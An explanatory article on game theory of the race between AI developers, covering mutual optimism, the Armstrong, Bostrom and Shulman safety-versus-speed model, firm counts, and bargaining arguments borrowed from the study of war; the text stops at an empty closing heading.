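# AI developers who disagree about who will win: when they keep racing and when they stop

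## The race and the beliefs that drive it

An AI race is a competition between developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. Being first or ahead benefits a developer, but going faster makes development less safe. Researchers study such races mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A developer has to act on guesses about its own chances, the danger and its rivals. Developers who read the same papers and incident reports can still guess very differently.

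### Who is racing, and for what

The best-known developers in the race are the American companies OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, including its DeepMind laboratory (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceX's xAI. Chinese developers include Alibaba. Many lesser-known developers are also in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most able people at every kind of mental work. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of those programmes.

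The lead changes hands often. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but added that the lead could be fleeting. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index of model ability that both companies cite. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup based on vendors' announcements, reports that all three big American laboratories released new flagship models within ten days that month. An outsider couldn't rule out any of the three from these results, and each can find reason for confidence in them.

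It is less clear what the winner gets. The columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several finish lines: AGI, talent, the best models, the best test scores, and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says the companies are after market share and investors' cash. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write mostly about rival states and examine a much bigger prize, a "decisive strategic advantage", or a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They use the word "race" only for competition for that prize, because a market has no finish line. In 2025 they denied that such a race was under way, partly because staff still moved between the leading laboratories and anyone could download many of the frontier models.

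The looser definition above covers both prizes, which are hard to separate by late 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion, a huge but ordinary commercial prize. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the same filing, which a company submits before it sells shares to the public, to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, competing for customers requires developing the technology that worries people most.

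### Why speed costs safety

Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave as intended and guarding them against misuse. The people who can do this work could instead be making the next model more capable, and both jobs need the same chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability, because tests and staged releases lower the risk but slow the developer down.

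One example of the contest over chips is OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on controlling future, more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that OpenAI broke the promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. In their example, racing doubles the speed of development, so a stronger generation replaces each one in half the time and researchers have half as long to study it. By the time models reach any given level of capability, researchers have learned less than they would have at the slower pace. Anthropic warns its investors of a similar risk, that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic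 investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A slower frontier can also slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the common arguments for racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 for roughly this reason, since models were then too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He also holds that companies can compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and he grants in the same essay that being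 ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Four beliefs that are easy to run together

One of Amodei's reasons for building AI is that holding back could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That argument combines three beliefs, namely that somebody else would build it, that this would be bad, and that they wouldn't stop just because Anthropic did. A fourth belief, about how likely AI is to go wrong whoever builds it, isn't part of the argument and has to be supplied separately. People who argue about the race often shift from one of these beliefs to another, and a developer can change its mind about one without changing its mind about the other three.

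A developer's *odds of winning*, or p, are the probability it gives to its own victory. For example, two colleagues competing for the same promotion might put their own chances at 70% and 60%. Only one of them can get the job, so the figures can't both be right, but each colleague can still believe their own. Theorists call this mutual optimism: rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%.

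The *disaster chance*, d, is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe that harms every developer, no matter which one causes it. Roussel and colleagues set this chance at 15% for a state that races. They base the figure on surveys in which, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. A single figure leaves out much of this spread of opinion, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. Amodei objects to treating the chance as fixed, arguing that it depends on how people build the systems. A developer who agrees with him needs a separate d for each possible winner.

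A developer's willingness to take risks also depends on *how bad a rival's victory would be*. A football fan may mind losing the cup to a club across town much more than losing it to a distant one, even if the chance of losing is the same. Roussel and colleagues rate this on a scale from 0, where the winner has no advantage over the loser, who shares in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A developer near 0 has little reason to take risks to come first, however good its odds of winning.

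The last belief is *trust*, the probability a developer gives to its rival being willing to stop if others do. For example, two bakers on the same street might both open on Sundays. Each would happily close if the other did, but opens because she doubts that the other would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an actor who races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, and so bring about what it feared.

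Different evidence bears on each of the four beliefs. Developers can learn something from a new benchmark table about who is ahead, but almost nothing about whether a rival would honour a deal. A laboratory accident bears on the chance of disaster, but may not change the odds of winning.

### Two reasons why beliefs differ

Rivals can hold different beliefs because they have different information or because they interpret the same information differently. An example with two pairs of running coaches and invented numbers illustrates the difference.

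In the first pair, each coach starts out thinking that the two runners are equally likely to win. Each then watches only her own runner train and sees a fast session. If a fast session is twice as likely from a runner who is going to win as from one who is going to lose, each coach now gives her own runner a two-thirds chance of winning, and the two figures add up to four thirds. When the coaches compare notes, each learns that the other runner was also fast. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, and both coaches go back to one half.

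The second pair watched both sessions together, so neither has information the other lacks. Each also ends up giving herself a two-thirds chance of winning, because she already believed that her own training method makes a win twice as likely as a defeat, and two equally fast sessions gave her no reason to change her mind.

The first pair of coaches had *private information*, something one side knows and the other doesn't. The second pair had a *disagreement*, meaning that their beliefs differed even when they had the same information. In both pairs, the coaches were confident and their figures couldn't both be right, but an honest conversation would settle only the first case. AI developers have private information, since each knows its own unreleased models far better than its rivals do, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will make them more secretive.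 It is much harder to tell how much their beliefs would still differ if they disclosed everything.

Much of economic theory rules out the second pair of coaches by assuming a *common prior*, which means that people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Any gap between two people's beliefs must then come from something one has seen and the other hasn't. The first pair fits this assumption because both coaches started out thinking the match was even.

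### Three small games

Players' beliefs affect their choices through the payoffs they expect, which game theorists write in a table. The central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. The table below uses made-up numbers, with your payoff first in each cell and your friend's second.

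| | Friend goes to your favourite | Friend goes to hers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You go to your favourite | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| You go to hers | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one at each shop. If your friend is at her favourite, you get 2 by joining her and 1 by going to yours, so you join her. The theory only identifies the outcomes that would last and doesn't predict which shop it will be.

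A *prisoner's dilemma* is less favorable to cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to present the case for racing, which they then argue against. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, not their size.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival stops, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if they stopped. Trust doesn't change this, because even a developer certain that its rival would stop would still race.

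Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the numbers. First they cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe. Each developer still does better by racing, since 1 beats 0 and 4 beats 3, but the result of the race is worse. Next they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even a clear winner may not get to dominate anyone. Racing against a rival who has stopped now gives no more than stopping does, so racing is no longer better in both cases. Cutting that figure again, to 2, produces a *coordination game*. This last cut is not in their table and is only an illustration, though one could defend it because a developer racing alone can still cause a disaster and suffer from it.

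| | Rival stops | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now stops if the other stops and races if the other races, so both stopping and both racing are equilibria. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they stop, but which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

Researchers dispute which of these games the AI race resembles. Opponents of a moratorium describe something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that stops just lets the other win. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint about two rival states, derive both games from a single model. When the states are close together and don't think losing control would be very bad, racing is the only stable outcome, a situation the preprint calls "preemption". If the states think losing control would be worse than that, the game becomes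 one of coordination. If they think it would be worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. The model also produces a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard, which has a small chance of overtaking, keeps racing. The model assumes that pausing is perfectly safe for the state that pauses, which favors pausing.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed amid that year's calls to slow down, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure fits both tables equally well, because stopping alone earns 0 in each. It doesn't show which game the developers are playing, because the games differ in what a developer does once its rival has stopped. Two developers may also be in different games, since each fills in the table from its own beliefs. One that thinks disaster unlikely may see a prisoner's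 dilemma where its more worried rival sees a coordination game.

### The question in two halves

The question is whether AI developers keep racing, and whether they race harder, when they see much the same evidence but each rates its own chance of winning higher than its rivals rate it. Whether to keep racing is the yes-or-no choice in the tables above. Racing harder means skipping more safety work for the sake of speed. A developer confident of a long lead might refuse to stop but still take its time over testing.

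*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe steps gave a larger immediate reward and moved the player along faster, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end. Falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development. However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, while the disaster that AI developers fear would affect all of them.

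## How race models turn the odds of winning into speed and risk

Developers decide how much safety work to skip based partly on how much skipping it would improve their odds of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this decision that many later researchers have built on.

### Skill minus safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

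The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions do not change this risk. For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 that cut its safety level to 0.3 and scores 0.2.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions. If µ is 10, most gaps between teams are too wide to close that way, but if µ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

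A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds a rival's victory. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies may have fairly low enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first isn't worth very much, or because the disaster would threaten the wider economy.

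### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, changing only what the teams know. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this was close to reality, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

In a race between two teams with a µ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team has a 50% chance of winning if both choose the same safety level. Suppose both start at 0.8 and one considers cutting its level to 0.79.

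The cut adds 0.01 to the team's score, which raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to the team, because that is the chance that its AI works, and a defeat is worth nothing. The gain is about 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The cut also makes the team's AI one percentage point more likely to fail, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens half the time. The loss is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

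Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. At that level, a further cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.01 × 0.5 and lose it the same amount, so neither can do better by changing its safety level. This is the Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but half of those wins now end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety.

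For any number of teams, the same comparison gives

safety level = µ / (enmity × number of teams),

or total safety if the result is more than 1. More skill in the contest makes the teams safer, while more enmity and more teams make them less safe.

### When each team knows its own strength

In the next version, each team learns its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with a capability of 0.6, when µ is 1, now knows that it has a 60% chance of being stronger than its one rival. In equilibrium the stronger team always wins, so these are also its odds of winning. The general formula is

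safety level = own capability / (enmity × (number of teams − 1) + 1),

again with a limit of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

The team with capability 0.6 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3. Cutting safety by 0.01 would now raise its odds of winning by two percentage points, because its rival also sets safety at half its capability, which limits the rival's possible scores to half the range. The gain is 0.02 × 0.3 and the loss is 0.01 × 0.6. Both equal 0.006, so the team has no reason to change.

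A weaker team takes more risk. At a capability of 0.2, a team expects to win only one time in five, so it would rarely face the extra danger, and it chooses a safety level of 0.1. The strongest possible team, which is sure to win, chooses 0.5. Both teams chose that level when they knew nothing, and every other team now chooses a lower one. On average, the stronger of the two teams has a capability of two thirds and so a safety level of one third, which makes the chance of disaster about 67%.

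### When everyone can see the leader

In the last version, all capabilities are public. The strongest team can always win, but it has to give up enough safety to discourage the team in second place.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The rival would do so, because an almost 20% chance of a working AI is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3. To beat that, the rival would have to drop every precaution, which would make disaster certain if it won.

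With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader could keep its safety level at 0.6. The rival could still win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it gets half the value of the leader's success, which is also 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When µ is 1, the average gap between two teams is one third, so with an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is again about 67%.

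### What raises and lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves. The table below shows the chance of disaster in each version, calculated from their formulas for a few sample values.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
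| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The zeros shouldn't be taken literally, because in the model any team can make its AI perfectly safe by going slowly enough. The direction of the changes matters more than the percentages. A higher µ or less enmity lowers the risk in every version. Armstrong and colleagues think that because µ depends on the technology, little can be done to raise it beyond favouring research in which cutting corners doesn't help much. They are more hopeful about enmity, which teams could reduce by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims.

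Extra teams always raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when all capabilities are public. They can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take big risks in this version, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

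### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

The teams in the table are always safest when they know nothing about where they stand. Such a team has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, whether far ahead, far behind or level with its rival. Once it knows more, it can take large risks in the situations where it gains from them.

The risk of disaster also depends on whether teams know each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own, a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When everything is public, a strong leader also cuts corners if another strong team is close behind. With two teams and an enmity of 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of disaster from 8% to 2% in the private case, but only from 23% to 12% in the public one. At low enmity and low µ, private knowledge can be riskier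 than public knowledge, as the third row of the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more in that situation and keep their knowledge to themselves when skill or enmity is high. They warn, however, that secrecy could undermine the trust an agreement needs.

This advice depends heavily on the model's rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Under that rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. A 2018 post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, calls this jump a "cliff" and argues that it drives the race to the bottom in simple models. In a real race, a team that puts slightly less into speed might still win by luck.

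*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a smoother rule, in which a developer's odds of winning equal its share of everyone's total performance. If two developers' systems perform at 55 and 45, their odds are 55% and 45%, and a tiny improvement raises the odds only a tiny amount. One commenter on the 2018 post argues that ignorance makes the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model safer because it smooths out the sudden jump in their odds of winning. If luck has already smoothed out that jump, and the runner-up can still earn a lot, extra information should do much less harm. Later models of private capability also give mixed results. Jensen and colleagues report that in one of them, making capabilities public usually lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and corner-cutting almost guarantees a win.

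The 2018 post also derives a rule for when to cut corners in a race without the cliff. A developer divides the proportional fall in the chance that its AI will be safe by the proportional rise in its odds of winning. If a small cut makes its AI 1% less likely to be safe and its victory 2% more likely, the ratio is one half. It should then make the cut only if losing to a rival would deprive it of more than half of what its own victory is worth.

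Because the rule uses proportions, a developer's starting odds matter. One extra percentage point raises a 10% chance of winning by a tenth, but an 80% chance by only an eightieth, so a developer with low odds has more reason to cut corners. In one example from the post, a careful player who doesn't mind who builds the AI, as long as it is safe, faces a reckless rival that is likely to win. A commenter corrected the post's arithmetic and found that the careful player should start to speed up only if its odds of winning are below one in four. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave similarly, as did the players who fell behind in the experiment described earlier.

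Another commenter doubts that a race with a single finish line describes the problem. A developer might instead play hundreds of rounds, and in each one receive money and power depending on how much it had invested in capabilities. A company that has to show investors something profitable this year would then be under pressure to invest in capabilities long before anyone won.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

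In the 2013 model, luck determines a team's capability, but AI companies can buy much of theirs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have each firm divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of what they call doom but delays AGI.

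They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts more of those resources toward speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed because the firms are trying to outpace one another.

The smoother rule from Jensen and colleagues, though not the 2026 model itself, helps illustrate why the number of rivals matters. A firm with one equal rival has a 50% chance of winning, and doubling its speed raises that by a third, to 67%. A firm with nine equal rivals starts at 10%, and doubling its speed raises that by more than four fifths, to about 18%. A firm with no rivals already has a 100% chance, so extra speed can't improve its odds.

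Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which disaster is so likely that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm instead of a positive one. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose ten firms are racing to build AGI, each with a one-in-ten chance of winning. There is a 60% chance of disaster, in which every firm loses 100. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100. The winner expects to lose 20, since it expects to gain 40 from the prize and lose 60 from disaster. A firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 60, assuming its departure doesn't make the others any safer. If it stays in, its chance of winning adds 4, so it expects to lose only 56. Each firm therefore stays in, although all ten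 would do better if nobody built AGI and they each got zero.

This could explain why the head of a company might warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita also told UChicago Harris that companies may want regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone eases the pressure on each firm to keep up.

### Policies that change the race

If extra firms make the race more dangerous, mergers could make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

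One policy option is to limit resources such as computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below it, extra resources can reduce the danger because firms put some of them into safety. Limiting chips could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous, while making a crowded race safer. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

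A firm could also commit to going slowly. If its rivals believe the promise, they should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Finally, a government could enter the race with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. This adds a competitor, but it may encourage private firms to be more careful.

Gan (2026), an economist using a different model, is less optimistic about promises made by one lab alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what happens when one of several labs adopts the pace that would be best for the whole group. Its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would if the same rule applied to every lab. The two models' results may differ partly because of what the rivals are competing for, since Gan finds that their response depends on how the prize works.

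Researchers also disagree about how the number of labs affects the race. Gan finds that more labs make each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given level of effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may put less effort into research, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who choose how much of a dangerous activity to engage in, and who are all in danger if the activity passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless, the opposite of the conclusion in the AGI paper he co-wrote a year later. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci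 (2026) find that competition can also cause delay, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments instead of rushing its own release. The number of competitors therefore isn't enough to predict how dangerous a race will be.

### What the teams agree on

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model may know different things, but they all agree on how the race works. Each team knows how many rivals there are, how much a cut in safety adds to a score and how likely each level of capability is, so the teams have a common prior.

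This keeps the teams' odds of winning consistent with each other. Two teams that know nothing each give themselves 50%, and if everything is public, the leader gives itself 100% and its rival zero. The odds can add up to more than 100% only when each team knows just its own capability. If µ is 1, teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give themselves 90% and 80%, but as with the first pair of running coaches, comparing capabilities would show the weaker team that it was going to lose. Some pairs of weak teams will also have odds that add up to less than 100%, and over many races the two kinds of error cancel out.

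Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a single critical number of firms for the whole industry, which makes sense if the firms agree about the prize and the danger. If one firm thought disaster unlikely and another thought it nearly certain, they would arrive at different critical numbers, and one could consider the market worth winning while the other did not.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can disagree about how expensive safety is, but not about who will win. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. Giving cheaper computing power to a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but giving it to one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes the race more dangerous. Each developer knows exactly what the others believe.

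None of these models covers the case of the second pair of coaches. If two developers studied the same benchmark results and each still gave itself a 70% chance of winning, the calculations above wouldn't apply. How much a team stands to lose by cutting a corner depends on how likely it thinks it is to win, and these two would use 70% where the model uses 50%. Each would also have to guess how many corners its rival would cut, while believing that the rival was wrong about who was ahead.

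## When each rival thinks it will win

Two developers don't have to race, even if they study the same benchmark results and each still expects to win. They could slow down together and share what they later earn. Each would compare its share with what it expects to get from racing, so a more confident developer would ask for a larger share.

### How much disagreement a deal can survive

This example and its numbers are made up for illustration. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing; otherwise, the winner takes the whole prize. If they pause, catch up on safety work and later share the prize, the chance of disaster falls to 5%. Each lab cares only about its average result, so it values a 50% chance of getting 100 at 50.

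If a lab's chance of winning is p, racing is worth 100 × 0.70 × p, or 70p. Half of the shared prize is worth 50 × 0.95, or 47.5. The lab therefore refuses an even split if p is higher than 47.5 / 70, or about 0.68. A lab can think it is the favourite and still accept half, because pausing raises the chance that there will be a prize at all from 0.70 to 0.95.

The labs could also agree on an uneven split. A pause is worth 95 to the two of them together, and each wants at least 70 times its own odds. Some split satisfies both only if

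first lab's odds + second lab's odds ≤ 95 / 70, or about 1.36.

If each lab thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each wants at least 45.5 from a deal. That adds up to 91, which is less than the 95 they would have to split, so they can make a deal. If each thinks its chance is 70%, each wants at least 49, and the total of 98 is more than a deal can provide. Together, the labs expect 98 from a race that is worth only 70 on average, but each thinks the other is overestimating its chances.

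The labs can disagree about who will win and still reach a deal only because pausing lowers the chance of disaster. If that chance stayed at 30% during a pause, the limit would be exactly 1, and any mutual optimism would rule out a deal.

Agreement gets harder with more labs because the limit of 1.36 applies to the sum of all the labs' estimates of their own chances of winning. If five labs each give themselves a 30% chance, each thinks it will probably lose, but their estimates add up to 1.5, which is over the limit. Each lab values racing at 21 and an equal fifth of the shared prize at 19, so they race.

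### When the leader wants more than half

An equal split can fail even if the labs agree about everything. Suppose both think that one lab, the leader, has an 80% chance of winning and the other has 20%. Racing is worth 56 to the leader, so it turns down half the shared prize, which is 47.5. The other lab would accept half, since racing is worth only 14 to it. They can make a deal only if the leader gets between about 59% and 85% of the shared prize.

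An outsider who sees a leading lab reject an equal deal therefore can't tell whether the lab is overconfident or is right about its lead and wants a share to match. Overconfidence and a real lead can also occur together. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 90% and the laggard puts its own at 40%, the two estimates add up to 130%. A deal is still possible, but only if the leader's share is between about 66% and 71%.

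An uneven deal also requires a prize that the labs can divide. In principle, a lab that is behind could accept a minority stake in the leader or a fixed share of its revenue. A decisive strategic advantage seems harder to divide.

### Why costly fights happen

This reasoning comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. In one example, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight, with the winner taking the whole $100. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

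If both are certain they would win, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, a deal requires that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.4. The cost of fighting plays the same role here as the extra chance of disaster in the two-lab example.

Fearon assumes that the two sides don't enjoy gambling. If they actively dislike it, they will accept a wider range of deals, because a guaranteed share is worth more to them than a gamble with the same average payoff. Cautious labs might therefore tolerate somewhat more disagreement than 1.36, and a founder who enjoyed gambling would tolerate less.

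He also doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

Fearon considers three reasons why both sides might overrate their chances. Leaders may be emotionally biased, for instance by nationalist ideas about their soldiers' courage. Analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may have private information. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational explanation, because he assumes a common prior. He finds disagreement due to complexity "entirely plausible" but attributes it to people's limited ability to work through a hard problem. AI is complicated enough for developers to disagree in this way, and they may still disagree about their odds after sharing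 evidence.

Private information isn't a complete explanation either, because both sides could gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that each side also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to bluff or to hide what it has. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over one.

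Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia wouldn't have believed an announcement that Japan's troops were good, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Russia kept refusing to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

If optimism comes from private information, each side should worry when the other also wants to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that this worry is enough to prevent a war. They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays anything.

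Alice might think that she should play with a 4, 5 or 6, since those numbers beat at least half of the possible rolls. Bob will reason in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should refuse to play with it, and so should Bob. Anyone who agrees to play must now have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. Only a 6 is left, but two sixes tie and both players still pay the fee, so neither of them ever plays.

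Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. If two countries have a common prior, reason correctly and both know that war is about to begin, mutual optimism won't lead them to fight. The result holds even if they reason badly in some ways, such as by ignoring unwelcome news.

The proof also assumes that either country alone can choose a settlement instead of war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. They give an example in which war is worth 1/4 to each side and the settlement gives 4/5 to one and 1/5 to the other. The second country prefers war, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it can't fight one because the first chooses to negotiate.

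Slantchev and Tarar use a more common model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. The first side doesn't know how strong its opponent is. A generous offer would certainly avoid a war but would give up more than necessary if the opponent were weak, while a low offer gives up less but risks a war.

The earlier example shows how this might work between labs. Lab A makes an offer to lab B, which knows whether its own odds of winning are 80% (strong) or 40% (weak). A doesn't know. Racing is worth 56 to a strong B and 28 to a weak one. If A offers 56, B always accepts and A keeps 39. If A offers 28, a weak B accepts and A keeps 67, but a strong B refuses and A has to race, which is worth only 14 to A.

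If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth about 51 to A on average, more than the 39 it would get by playing safe. So A makes the low offer, and the labs race if B is strong. A would play safe only if it thought the chance that B is strong was above about 53%.

In this case, A gives itself a 48% chance of winning and a strong B gives itself 80%. These probabilities add up to 1.28, below the limit of 1.36, so a deal that suits both labs exists. They miss it because A gambles that B is weak. A low enough sum makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee one when the labs have secrets.

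Fey and Ramsay reply that once B refuses, A is no longer optimistic and would like to offer 56, but the rules of the game end the bargaining there. Slantchev and Tarar agree that a refusal ends A's optimism when B can be only strong or weak. With three possible strengths, though, A may stay optimistic after a refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also show that if A could always reopen talks and prevent a fight, it would have no reason to concede anything, and B would have to accept terms it found worse than war.

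Slantchev and Tarar also argue that the dice game leaves out bluffing. Alice has no reason to ask for a game when her number is bad, so her request is evidence that her number is good. But a weak country may threaten war to get better terms, so its opponent learns little from the threat. A developer that says it is sure to win could also be bluffing.

### Which side of the argument fits AI labs

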